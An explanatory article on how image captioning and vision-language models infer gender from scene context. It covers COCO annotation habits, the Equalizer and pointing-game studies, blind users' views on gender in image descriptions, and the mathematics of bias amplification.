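# How image captioning models infer gender and other traits from stereotypical context

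## How a captioning model comes to write "man" or "woman"

Image captioning models generate a sentence that describes a picture. If the picture shows a person, the sentence needs a noun for that person, and the most common English nouns for an adult, "man" and "woman", state a gender. Suppose a photograph shows a snowboarder in a helmet, goggles and padded jacket, too far away for their face or build to be visible. A captioning model may still write "a man riding a snowboard down a hill". Since nothing visible about the rider supports "man", the word comes from contextual cues (things in the image other than the person), here the board and the snow, and from patterns in the model's training text. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, reproduces real captions in which a model wrote "a man" for a motorcyclist and a horse rider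 whose gender nobody could tell from the photographs.

Such a guess most affects blind people, who hear image descriptions through a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) and cannot check them against the image. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) studied how 28 blind and low-vision people use these descriptions on news sites, social networks, shopping sites, job sites and dating platforms. Few images have descriptions written by people; *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of 0.1 per cent for images posted on Twitter in 2019. It also cites some evidence that screen-reader users trust machine-written descriptions too much. Companies that generate descriptions automatically need a policy on whether to mention gender, and *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examines the one Facebook adopted. Wrong guesses also affect search, since an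 engine that matches queries against captions will miss a woman on a snowboard if her caption says "man". Developers who train new models on machine-written captions include those guesses in the training data.

### Word by word

A captioning model produces its sentence one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these steps:

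$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{0:t-1},\, I)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $w_0$ is a marker for the start of the sentence, and $w_{0:t-1}$ is everything written before position $t$. The sentence ends when the model produces a stop marker. In the snowboard picture the model might, after "a", give "man" a probability of 0.5, "person" 0.3 and "woman" 0.1 (the numbers are invented). A program that always takes the most likely word then prints "man", and the caption doesn't show that half of the probability went to other words. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), a Google paper whose design much later work on gender adopted, used a somewhat wider search. It keeps the 20 best partial sentences at every step but still outputs a single sentence with a single noun for the person.

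The formula conditions each word on the image $I$ and the preceding words $w_{0:t-1}$. The trained weights also store a language prior, the probability the model would give each next word based on the preceding words alone. If the training captions mention men more often than women, this prior makes "man" more likely than "woman" after "a", even without an image.

The image can reinforce the prior as well as correct it, because the snowboard is also part of $I$. Training maximises the probability of the annotators' words by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_{0:t-1}, I)$ over all the examples. This loss does not distinguish the person's pixels from the board's. If the board helps to predict "man", training strengthens the link between the two, so an unsupported "man" can come from the text, the scene or both.

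Most captions open with their subject, so the model conditions the rest of the caption on the gender word, which can lead it to add details that are not in the image. Bhargava found that a model wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for three photographs that showed neither a suit nor a tie. In the training captions, "suit" follows 433 of the 2,658 occurrences of "a man in a" (about one in six), which was apparently often enough for the model to write it even when the image showed no suit.

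### The 2018 design and the current one

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) made the snowboarder a standard example. Its base model follows *Show and Tell*, by Vinyals and colleagues. An image network, InceptionV3, turns the photograph into a list of numbers, which set the starting state of an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one word to the next. The image enters only once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues had tried feeding it in again at every step, but the captions got worse because the network fitted noise in the image. The LSTM therefore receives the rider, board and slope together in one initial summary. It also learned English only from image descriptions, so its prior reflects how people caption photographs.

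Vision-language models, which now write most captions, take both an image and text as input. An image encoder feeds a large language model, which also receives a written prompt. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, write the output as drawn from $P(\hat{y} \mid I, p)$, where $I$ is the image and $p$ is the prompt. The language model has usually been trained on far more text than any caption collection contains. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) attributes these models' tendency to fall back on memorised text patterns to that imbalance. The prior now reflects how people write about snowboarders in all kinds of text, not just captions.

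One can measure such a prior by taking the image away. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a test that asks a model a multiple-choice question without the picture, then asks it again with the picture. When the picture shows the first answer to be wrong, the test counts how often the model keeps that answer. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, compared eleven models on four wordings of questions about the same 540 images. Without the images, the open-weight models scored between 1 and 9 per cent, so the questions required looking, yet every model lost accuracy on the hardest wording. Both benchmarks were built for visual questions in general. They show that current models rely on text, but do not measure how much models rely on it when choosing a gender word for a caption.

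Another difference is that developers then tune the combined model on instructions and on people's judgements of its answers, which can teach it to hold back when describing people. How much it does so is hard to tell from outside, but *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) offers some evidence from interviews with users of Be My AI, an app that describes photographs to blind people. One user recalled that the app called a woman with short hair just "a person". But the app does ordinarily state gender, and another user said it got someone's gender wrong after mistaking a hidden ponytail for cropped hair, a cue on the person rather than in the background.

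The measured gap between errors on women and errors on men is much smaller in recent models. The 2018 base model, after further training on COCO, the caption collection described below, named the wrong gender for 34 per cent of the images of women and 4 per cent of the images of men, a gap of 30 points. Xiang and colleagues tested six recent open models on 2,130 COCO photographs of single people and found a gap of at most 1.7 points. A neutral word such as "person" does not count as an error in either study. The comparison is loose because Xiang and colleagues kept only images with unambiguous gender labels, and a model with a small gap could still make many errors on both men and women. Nor does a small gap in captions show that the prior has disappeared. One of the six models, MiniCPM-o 2.6, had a gap of 0.09 points in captions but 27.5 points, with more errors on women, when it had to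 choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work.

### What the annotators wrote

Most of this research relies on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to describe the photographs. Five workers described each image, which gave 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images. The instructions didn't mention gender. They told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details, proper names, guesses about the past or future, and what a person might be saying.

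Annotators often mention gender when left to choose their own words. Burns and colleagues report that more than half of the words for people in the COCO training captions are gendered, and that annotators write "man" for a snowboarder even when the gear hides every sign of gender. Bhargava prints the five captions of one such rider, in which two annotators wrote "woman", two wrote "man" or "guy", and one wrote "snowboarder". The guesses were less balanced for two other images. Three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person" for a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, while three wrote "woman" and two wrote "person" for a figure under a red umbrella by the water. Bhargava had the impression that guesses of "man" are much more common, but could not count them because someone would first have to decide for every image whether the gender shows.

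Among COCO images of one person, 77 have four captions with a female word and one with a male word, and 47 have the reverse. COCO contains far more images of men than of women, so one would expect the second number to be larger. If the majority is right in these cases, annotators are more likely to mistake a woman for a man than a man for a woman.

Annotators made guesses of this kind before COCO, and not only about gender. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a similar collection, whose creators had assumed that the descriptions contain only what the image shows. One photograph shows a bald man with folded arms facing a blond young woman. Three of the five annotators described the pair as a boss or manager and a subordinate. Two of those three wrote "her boss", which puts the man in charge; the third did not say which of them was the manager. Van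 Miltenburg calls this an unwarranted inference, a statement that goes beyond what the visual data can support, and gives examples involving people's occupations, family relations and reasons for acting. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports the same habit among Dutch and German annotators, who often assumed that a woman with an infant was the mother.

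People also tend to mention what surprises them and leave the ordinary unsaid. This is called reporting bias, and the usual example is "male nurse", since people rarely write "female nurse". It differs from guessing, where annotators fill in the expected gender when the image doesn't show one. In reporting bias, they explicitly mark a gender that is visible and unexpected. COCO shows a slight, similar pattern, with annotators using neutral words such as "person" somewhat more often for men. Bhargava counted images where at least four of five annotators used a gendered word and none disagreed about the gender. One annotator chose a neutral word for 39 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women. A model trained on these captions learns all of this together, and nothing in them marks whether an annotator who wrote "man" saw the person's gender or assumed it.

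### Labels made from captions

COCO labels the people in its images as "person" and doesn't record gender, so to study bias, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, took gender labels from the captions. They labelled an image "man" if any of its five captions contained that word and none contained "woman", and applied the reverse rule for "woman". They excluded images whose captions contained both words. With these labels, they found that snowboards, boats and tennis rackets are associated with men in COCO, and knives, forks and spoons with women, and that trained models exaggerated these associations. Burns and colleagues used the same rule, and their subset has roughly one image labelled "woman" for every three labelled "man".

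The rule drops the snowboarder above because the annotators contradicted each other, but it keeps the motorcyclist as a "man" because everyone who guessed made the same guess. It therefore removes many of the images on which annotators disagreed and keeps those on which they shared an assumption. When a test includes an image like the motorcyclist's, inferring "man" from the motorcycle counts as correct, while writing "woman" on equally little evidence counts as a gender error.

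For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had three workers label each of 28,315 people in COCO as male, female or unsure. The researchers had left out the smallest figures, but 26.6 per cent of the people were still labelled "unsure". They then compared the new labels with existing caption-derived labels for 5,413 images. The two sets agreed on 66.3 per cent of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4 per cent. The other 32.3 per cent could not reliably take a single gender label, for instance because the person was too small or because men and women appeared together. The caption-derived labels were therefore seldom wrong about a clearly visible gender, but about a third of them assigned a single gender where careful viewers would not.

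Even a careful viewer can report only perceived gender, the gender an observer assigns from appearance, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify. Burns and colleagues say that their labels describe outward appearance and neither sex nor gender identity. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky warn that their labels may differ from how the person identifies, and the workers who did their labelling disagreed most over children, hidden faces and people who depart from convention, such as women with short hair. Most of the studies also use only two categories, usually with a note that this is too few, so a non-binary person in a COCO photograph is labelled a man or a woman, or is left out of the data. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and say this matters because others use misrepresentation to harass people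 who are not cisgender. An error rate of 5 per cent in this literature means that captions contradicted the onlookers' label in five cases out of a hundred. It does not measure how often the onlookers misread the person, which cannot be determined from the captions.

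## What counts as evidence for a gender word

An error rate doesn't measure how a model chose a gender word. A model that writes "man" for every snowboarder will agree with people who view the photos in most cases, even if nothing about the snowboarders themselves affected its output. Judging whether the model had good grounds for the word requires deciding which parts of a photograph are evidence about the person in it.

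### Cues on the person and cues in the scene

Direct evidence of gender is whatever would probably change about a person's appearance if someone of another gender took their place in the photograph, doing the same thing in the same setting. This usually means the face, the build and any facial hair. Contextual cues, such as a snowboard or a slope, would stay the same. A cue is stereotypical if social expectation or frequency in the data ties it to one group. Stereotypical cues can be in the scene, such as a kitchen, or on the person, such as a pink jacket.

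Burns and colleagues classify evidence by location alone. They use COCO's outline of each person, treating every pixel inside it as appropriate evidence for a gender word and every pixel outside it as inappropriate. A computer can apply this rule to thousands of images. The rule usually gives the same result as the replacement test, but some photographs are harder to judge.

If a photograph of a kitchen shows only a pair of hands, "a person chopping vegetables" is as much as the image supports, even though the hands might offer weak direct evidence, such as their size, or a stereotypical cue, such as nail polish. In COCO, a kitchen makes "woman" more likely but still slightly less likely than "man", despite the stereotype. Burns and colleagues give a ratio of about 95 women to 100 men for kitchen images, in a dataset with roughly one woman for every three men, so the kitchen raises the share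 of women from about a quarter to just under a half. One photograph in the paper's supplement shows only someone's hands and arms, and Equalizer's caption for it used "person". Equalizer is a version of the base model that the researchers retrained to depend less on the scene.

If a man stood in place of a person seen from behind in a dress, he would probably be wearing something else. The dress therefore passes the replacement test, but only because of a convention about who wears dresses. Most onlookers would say "woman", which would be correct as a report of perceived gender but could still be wrong about the person. The caption "a person in a long red dress" describes what is visible and leaves any inference about gender to the reader.

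The two rules give different results for a masked figure in a nurse's uniform. The location rule accepts the uniform as evidence because it lies inside the person's outline. But a man in the same job would wear much the same tunic and trousers, so the uniform is good evidence for the word "nurse" and gives no further information about this nurse's gender. A model that writes "woman" here relies on the proportion of nurses who are women. This is the same kind of inference as in the snowboard example, except that the cue is on the person's body.

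In the last case, a woman sits in plain view beside a laptop, as in the photograph that opens Burns and colleagues' paper. The base model captioned it as a man at a desk with a laptop computer, and a heat map of the image regions that mattered most for "man" was strongest on the laptop. The model apparently did not use the direct evidence available. The next photograph shows a male tennis player. The same model correctly wrote "man", but the heat map was again strongest away from the player. An error count would catch only the first problem, because the tennis caption is correct.

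### The argument for relying on the person

Burns and colleagues hold that gender words should depend on the person's appearance and not on the location or nearby objects. In a workshop version of the paper they describe a fair captioning model as one that "would not presume a specific gender without appropriate evidence". They state this position more than they argue for it. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

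1. A caption reports what one particular image shows.
2. A gender word in the caption is a claim about the person in that image.
3. A scene supports only a claim about how often men or women appear in such scenes.
4. So the gender word should rest on the person, or the caption should leave it out.

The first premise fits the instructions for COCO annotators, who were told not to guess what happened before or after the photograph. However, people often need context to report what an image shows. Burns and colleagues mention that a computer mouse is easier to recognise when there is a computer in the picture, and they don't object to a model using that context. A model that calls a grey blob beside a keyboard a "mouse" relies on the same kind of frequency evidence that the third premise rules out for "man", so the argument would also rule out "mouse" if it applied to every word in a caption.

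Gender differs from other details in a caption because a mistake about it can hurt someone. Burns and colleagues say that a wrong guess may offend, and *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* likewise contrasts mislabelling a sensitive personal characteristic with mistaking an apple for a pear. With this extra premise, the argument supports a higher standard of evidence where errors hurt people. That claim is more modest than a general theory of captions and easier to defend.

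The caption "A man riding a snowboard" has no "probably" in it, so a guess about the rider's gender reads the same as an observation. Captions could indicate uncertainty. According to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Facebook experimented with reporting a confidence level for each item in its automatic descriptions, but users found the levels cumbersome and hard to interpret. The company instead began every description with "Image may contain", which applies the same hedge to obvious and doubtful items.

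The third premise looks vulnerable, because all recognition from images is statistical. A beard supports "man" only because most people with beards are men. But every snowboarder has a board, so a model that relies on it will give them all the same gender word and can never pick out the women, however strong the association is. If 99 of every 100 riders were men, it would still call the hundredth a man, though her face or build might support "woman" if the image showed them.

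A caption may leave gender out, but Burns and colleagues point out that a model with no gender words in its vocabulary would not describe people the way people do, even though it would make no gender errors. Bhargava likewise wants a gendered word when the person's gender is visible, and considers neutral wording equally important when it is not.

### Two objections: accuracy and clothing

A developer might reply that using the scene makes captions more accurate on average, and some of the figures from Burns and colleagues support this. Their base model named the wrong gender in 7.3 per cent of snowboard images and 7.2 per cent of baseball images, compared with 8.1 and 11.3 per cent for Equalizer. The snowboard difference may be chance, but the direction makes sense because a model that relies on the scene to write "man" will seldom be wrong when nearly everyone in the pictures is a man.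 Equalizer did better in scenes with more women, with errors on 17.6 per cent of umbrella images and 18.1 per cent of kitchen images, compared with 30.3 and 27.7 per cent for the base model.

Average accuracy also doesn't show who gets the wrong word. If nine in ten snowboarders are men, a model that always writes "man" is right nine times in ten but wrong about every woman. The average also holds only while the mix of people stays the same. When Burns and colleagues tested the base model on equal numbers of women and men instead of the usual one to three, its error rate rose from 12.8 to 19.3 per cent. A captioning service can't choose whose photographs it receives, and a women's snowboarding club that uploads its pictures would repeatedly get "man" from a model with excellent average accuracy. Relying on context to improve accuracy is therefore reasonable only for someone who expects the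 same mix of people as in the training data and does not mind that the errors fall on the same few.

The objection about clothing is harder to answer because hair and clothes are stereotyped too, so a rule that admits everything inside the person's outline admits many stereotypes. Burns and colleagues concede that their model can use clothing such as dresses to predict gender and that this may not be appropriate for every application. Bhargava considered using only the face and called the choice of criterion subjective, but trained on whole bodies after finding that most COCO images have no face clear enough to use. If hair and clothes didn't count as evidence, captions of everyday photographs would often have to leave out gender words.

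Clothes and hair can be better evidence of gender than an activity like snowboarding, because people often choose them knowing how others will read them, and few people take up snowboarding to signal their gender. One participant interviewed by Bennett and colleagues tried to signal being queer through appearance and found it disturbing when people looked at a photo and saw someone else. A few of the non-binary and transgender participants used clothing to convey their gender and wanted describers to infer it correctly, as a form of affirmation.

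But plenty of people dress for the weather or for work, and some women have short hair because they like it. Be My AI made this kind of error for one user when it mistook a hidden ponytail for cropped hair. A model that followed the rule of Burns and colleagues perfectly would stop making mistakes about people who do unexpected things, such as the woman on the snowboard, but it would still make them about people who look unexpected, such as a woman whom strangers also take for a man.

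### Whether a description should state gender at all

The most radical objection is that, because appearance does not settle identity, even a clear view of someone's face cannot justify "woman". On this view, a caption should never state gender unless somebody has asked the person. Facebook drew roughly this conclusion for its automatic alt text, the descriptions it has attached to users' photographs since 2016. It left out "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", reasoning that gender is more complex, personal and dependent on culture than what a photograph may show.

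*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* distinguishes three doubts that can support such a policy. The software may misclassify what it is given. Gender may not be a fixed category that any software, however good, could read from a picture. Or mentioning gender may draw attention to something irrelevant in a particular photograph. Greater accuracy addresses only the first doubt, so a current model's low error rate against onlookers' labels does not resolve the other two.

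The paper compares Facebook's policy with those of two museums that write their descriptions by hand. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago uses "person" unless gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York allows a gender word where gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The "or" lets a describer write "woman" on appearance alone, and the museum's own examples state gender throughout. This policy is based on equal access, the principle that blind visitors should be told what sighted visitors can see. Museums also have time to consult records or the people portrayed. The Chicago museum held some 2,500 works when the paper appeared, while Facebook received 350 million images a day.

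Blind people have argued both for and against including gender in image descriptions. Stangl and colleagues' participants wanted to know the gender of people in photographs on social networks. Of the 25 screen-reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed, 11 often wondered what people looked like and thought this information should be available to them. One argued that sighted people form judgements from visual clues all the time, and that withholding these clues implies blind people don't need to. Several described practical problems caused by not having this information. One man disagreed with an activist online without knowing she was a woman, and she told him he was being typical of a man talking to a woman.

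The same interviews contain the strongest evidence against guessing. Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that others had misrepresented them. Nine of the 11 who were non-binary or transgender said this had hurt them significantly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour (three participants belonged to both groups). Some participants treated an app that guesses gender from a photograph as a party game, but others found it frustrating. The app had called one of them, who was neither a man nor a woman, a 35-year-old woman one time and a 50-year-old man another.

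Bennett and colleagues asked participants whether companies should release software that describes race, gender and disability. Six were in favour despite the risk of bias, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with certain problems, and ten doubted that such software was appropriate at all. These numbers don't measure what blind people in general want, because the first author deliberately recruited through activist groups to reach people whom software often misidentifies. The interviews also predate current vision-language models.

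Studies with newer systems are also small. *Beyond Visual Perception* draws on interviews with 14 users of Be My AI. Participants appreciated detailed descriptions of people, and one was pleased to learn from a photo that a friend was East Asian. But eight had received inaccurate or insensitive descriptions. One objected when the app called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair, and preferred "a woman with grey hair". Her correction replaces the judgement about age with a visible feature but keeps the word "woman".

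*ADCanvas* (2026) describes a study of 12 blind and low-vision people who used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write audio descriptions for videos. The assistant declined to categorise people by their appearance when asked, but its scripts contained phrases such as "the man". One participant found out the man's name and had the assistant replace "the man", "the guy" and "a man" with it throughout the script. Using a name avoids guessing the person's gender, but it tells listeners little about someone they have never heard of. A service that supplied names automatically would also need face recognition, which raises privacy problems.

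Of the 25 participants Bennett and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought that when a describer can't ask the person how they identify, it is more respectful to describe their appearance and leave out their identity. Listeners who hear "a person with long hair and a necklace" learn what a sighted viewer sees and can decide privately whether to infer a gender. Two participants, however, said that if a sighted describer has assumed a gender, the description should include that assumption.

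Such phrases may not be very neutral. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 phrases for physical attributes from novels, people and language models. They asked 304 raters in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each attribute. Each rater judged a given attribute for only one of the three, so nobody compared them directly. Raters tied 53 per cent of the attributes significantly more strongly to one gender than to the others. The effect was clearest for phrases that people supplied. The more readily raters applied one of these phrases to women, the less readily they applied it to men (a correlation of −0.61), while the correlation for phrases from novels was mildly positive. The everyday descriptions that captions are likely to use may therefore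 be the most gendered.

The study has limits as a test of captions. It asked raters to link a gender to attributes, while a listener has to infer a gender from an attribute such as "long hair". The raters also saw each phrase alone. Even so, *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* raises a related concern that sparse descriptions give their few details too much weight. Sighted people draw on many subtle cues at once, so a listener who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may conclude more from that one crude cue than a viewer would. The attributes that raters in Wan and colleagues' study tied most strongly to non-binary people were also the rarest, so a listener who infers a gender will probably infer "man" or "woman".

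Describing appearance is still better than stating a guess about gender, because the listener knows what the conclusion rests on and no company has publicly assigned a gender to anybody. But the description is not entirely neutral, since choosing which details to include also means choosing what to signal. Facebook, for example, removed "man" and "woman" from its list but kept "beard" and "jewelry".

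All of this concerns people whose appearance is visible. Neither the case for equal access nor the case against misgendering justifies inferring "man" from a snowboard, since a sighted viewer of that photograph wouldn't know the rider's gender either.

### The pointing game

A caption that rests on the snowboard may be word for word the same as one that rests on the rider. A prediction is right for the right reasons if it is correct and also rests on appropriate evidence, here the person. To check the second half, Burns and colleagues used a test called the pointing game. For each image they computed a heat map showing which regions mattered most for the word "man" or "woman", and found its highest point. If that point fell inside the person's outline, the image was a hit. Accuracy is the share of hits:

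$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

They made the heat maps in two ways. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in the network's internal features would change the score of a word. Applied to the last convolutional layer of the image network, it gives an 8 × 8 grid of weights. The other method, occlusion, treats the model more like a sealed box. It divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid, blanks one cell at a time and records

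$$s_c=-\log p(w_t=\text{man}\mid w_{0:t-1},\,I_c)$$

where $I_c$ is the image with cell $c$ blanked. The cell with the largest $s_c$ is the one whose removal makes "man" least likely. For images of women the word is "woman".

The test set had 500 images of men and 500 of women. Burns and colleagues gave the models the annotators' captions, so the maps explain the annotator's gender word, which the model might not have chosen. They report the same trends for captions the models wrote. The table gives the percentage of hits, with a randomly placed point for comparison. "Upweighted" is the base model trained with a tenfold penalty for mistakes on gender words.

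| Model | Grad-CAM: women | Grad-CAM: men | Grad-CAM: all | Occlusion: women | Occlusion: men | Occlusion: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 22.6 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Base model | 39.8 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Upweighted | 43.3 | 36.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| Equalizer | 49.9 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 |

The base model did better than chance, but the peak of its map missed the person in well over half of the images under either method. Equalizer improved on it by about 11 points but still missed in roughly half. When the peak missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for "woman" and on trucks, couches and pizzas for "man". This is good evidence that the 2018 models used the scene when choosing gender words. The models rank in the same order under both methods, but the scores for the base model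 and Equalizer differ by about six points, so the exact percentages depend on the method.

A hit is much weaker evidence than a miss, because a peak on the person does not show which features there the model used. Relying on the nurse's uniform, a dress or a necktie would also produce a hit. The maps are coarse too; on an image 299 pixels wide, each cell of the 8 × 8 grid spans about 37 pixels, enough to cover both a hand and the racket it holds. And because the game scores only the highest point, a map with its peak on the rider and most of its remaining weight on the board counts the same as one that lies wholly on the rider.

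The maps show which regions affect the probability of "man", but the question is why the model preferred "man" to "woman". Suppose, in an invented example, that a model gives "man" a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.1 for an image of a snowboarder. With the rider blanked out, these fall to 0.05 and 0.01 because the model starts to describe an empty slope. The map therefore peaks on the rider, and the image counts as a hit. Yet "man" is five times as likely as "woman" in both cases, so the rider affected whether the model mentioned a person, and the choice of gender came from something else. A map of the ratio $p(\text{man})/p(\text{woman})$ would better show what led the model to choose "man" over "woman".

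In another test, Burns and colleagues filled in the whole outline of each person with the image's average colour and counted the gender words in the captions. A model that took gender only from the person should then write "man" and "woman" about equally often. Equalizer, which had the best score in the pointing game, wrote "man" 1.98 times as often as "woman". For the base model the ratio was above 3.45, higher than the roughly three to one in the data. The person's silhouette was still visible and may give something away, but it hardly explains the surplus of "man". Equalizer therefore still had a preference for "man" that did not come from the person's visible features.

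A better pointing score does not guarantee fewer mistakes either. The upweighted model beat the base model by seven points on the occlusion maps, but its overall gender error rate on the ordinary test set was slightly higher, at 13.6 against 12.8 per cent. Bhargava objected that Equalizer's training encourages reliance on the person without guaranteeing it, and instead trained gender classifiers on crops of the person. Removing the scene ensures that the classifier cannot use the snowboard as evidence, which a heat map cannot ensure, but the crop still contains the nurse's uniform.

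## Why models exaggerate the associations they learn

If 70 per cent of the training photographs with an umbrella show a woman, a captioning model will often write "woman" for more than 70 per cent of new umbrella photographs. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output ties a group to an object or activity more strongly than the human-written data does. This can happen even if the model has learned the proportion exactly, because it still has to produce one word for each photograph.

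### One hundred umbrellas

Burns and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical example in which umbrella images are 70 per cent women and 30 per cent men in the data, but 85 and 15 per cent in a model's captions. They don't derive these figures, but one simple assumption produces them exactly. Suppose there are 100 umbrella photographs, 70 of women and 30 of men, and gender is visible in half of each group. The other 50 photographs (35 of women and 15 of men) show, say, a figure in a long raincoat from behind.

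Suppose the model gets the visible half right, writing "woman" 35 times and "man" 15 times. In the other half, its only clue is the umbrella, which makes "woman" more likely than "man" by 70 to 30. A model that always writes the more likely word therefore writes "woman" for all 50, bringing the total to 85. All 15 of its errors are on men, so half the men in the set get the wrong word.

The model could instead sample its words, writing "woman" for a random 70 per cent of the unclear photographs and "man" for the rest. The share of "woman" then returns to 70 per cent, but the errors increase. On average, the model calls 30 per cent of the 35 women "man" and 70 per cent of the 15 men "woman", which is 10.5 errors of each kind, or 21 in total. It could also write "person" whenever gender isn't visible.

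| What the model writes when gender is not visible | "woman" | "man" | "person" | Errors on women | Errors on men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier word | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A word sampled at 70:30 (average) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| "Person" | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, let $p$ be the larger group's share of the images and $v$ the fraction in which gender is visible. If the model always chooses the likelier word when gender isn't visible, the larger group's share rises from $p$ in the images to $p+(1-v)(1-p)$ in the captions. The increase, $(1-v)(1-p)$, is also the error rate, because each extra use of the likelier word mislabels someone from the smaller group. Sampling words in proportion to the groups' shares gives an error rate of $2(1-v)\,p\,(1-p)$, which is higher whenever $p$ is above one half. So if the model has to name a gender and every error counts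 the same, always choosing the likelier word is the most accurate policy, even though it amplifies the association. Each guess is the best available for its photograph, and the exaggeration is visible only across the whole set of captions.

"Person" avoids both problems, but a model trained on annotators' captions doesn't reliably choose it. For the blurred motorcyclist described earlier, three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". A model that has learned those proportions and outputs the most likely word will write "man" for every such picture, leaving out the neutral word as well as the minority gender. Current models do mostly use neutral words when gender is unclear. But when Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji made them guess for *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), four of them called every faceless chef male, although 26 per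 cent of chefs in the United States are women.

### Weak evidence

Photographs don't divide neatly into those that show gender and those that don't. Many offer a little evidence, such as a blurred outline or part of a haircut. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, work out what the most accurate possible classifier does in that situation. They assume two classes whose features follow bell curves of the same width and are independent of one another within each class. Applied to the umbrellas, their result gives the share of images that such a classifier would label "woman":

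$$P(\text{woman})=p\,\Phi\!\left(t+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)+(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(t-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad t=\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term covers women labelled "woman", and the second covers men labelled "woman". Here $p$ is the true share of women, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. $D$ is the distance between the average woman and the average man on the visible features, in units of the spread within each group. The term $t$ is how far the proportion in the data tilts the decision towards "woman". When $D$ is large, the visible features are good evidence and $t$ is small.

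When women make up 70 per cent of the images, the formula gives "woman" for 73 per cent of them at $D=2$, 83 per cent at $D=1$ and 96 per cent at $D=0.5$. A smaller $D$ means weaker evidence about the person, so the proportion in the data determines the answer in more cases. The excess also depends on how unequal the groups are. At $D=1$ it is about 8 points when the larger group makes up 60 per cent of the images and 14 points at 80 per cent, but only 9 points at 90 per cent, where there is little room above the true share. When the groups are equal, there is no excess.

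Leino and colleagues call this part of amplification unavoidable because any change to the classifier would make it less accurate. That holds for a classifier with two labels, but a captioning model can replace its guess about gender with "person" rather than with a worse guess.

Another part of amplification does not improve accuracy. Leino and colleagues generated data with two equally common classes, but with far more weak cues for one class than for the other. When examples were scarce, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gave the weak cues too much weight, and the model predicted the class with more of them too often, by 24 points in one such dataset. A captioning model could make a similar error with a snowboarding photograph, since the board, the slope, the helmet and the ski lift may each be a weak cue for "man".

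A real image network that labelled celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not also showed an excess. The two labels were almost equally common, but the network over-predicted one by 7.7 percentage points. Discarding its least influential features cut the excess to 0.2 points without reducing accuracy, which went from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent.

### What researchers measured between 2017 and 2021

Zhao and colleagues reported the effect in 2017, in models that recognise activities and objects but do not write captions. Their best-known example comes from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Men did the cooking in 33 per cent of the training images that showed cooking, but in 16 per cent of the model's predictions for new images, so the share of women rose from about two-thirds to 84 per cent. The paper's abstract instead gives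 the gap between the women's share and the men's, which grew from 33 to 68 percentage points.

Cooking was an unusually strong case. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points for imSitu activities and 3.6 points for COCO objects, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. It rose to 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects in which one gender made up at least 70 per cent of the training examples. The formula above gives a similar rise as the skew grows, over most of its range. Some individual shifts were large. For example, men's share of "serving" fell from 40 per cent in training to 12 per cent in the predictions, and "tuning" went from 88 per cent male to entirely male.

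The 2018 captioning model wrote "person" for about a fifth of both women and men. In the test by Burns and colleagues, its error rates were 34.1 per cent for women and 4.2 per cent for men, or 42 and 5 per cent counting only captions that stated a gender. Women appeared in roughly a quarter of the images but accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. The umbrella example shows an extreme form of the same pattern, except that women are the larger group there, whereas men are the larger group in COCO.

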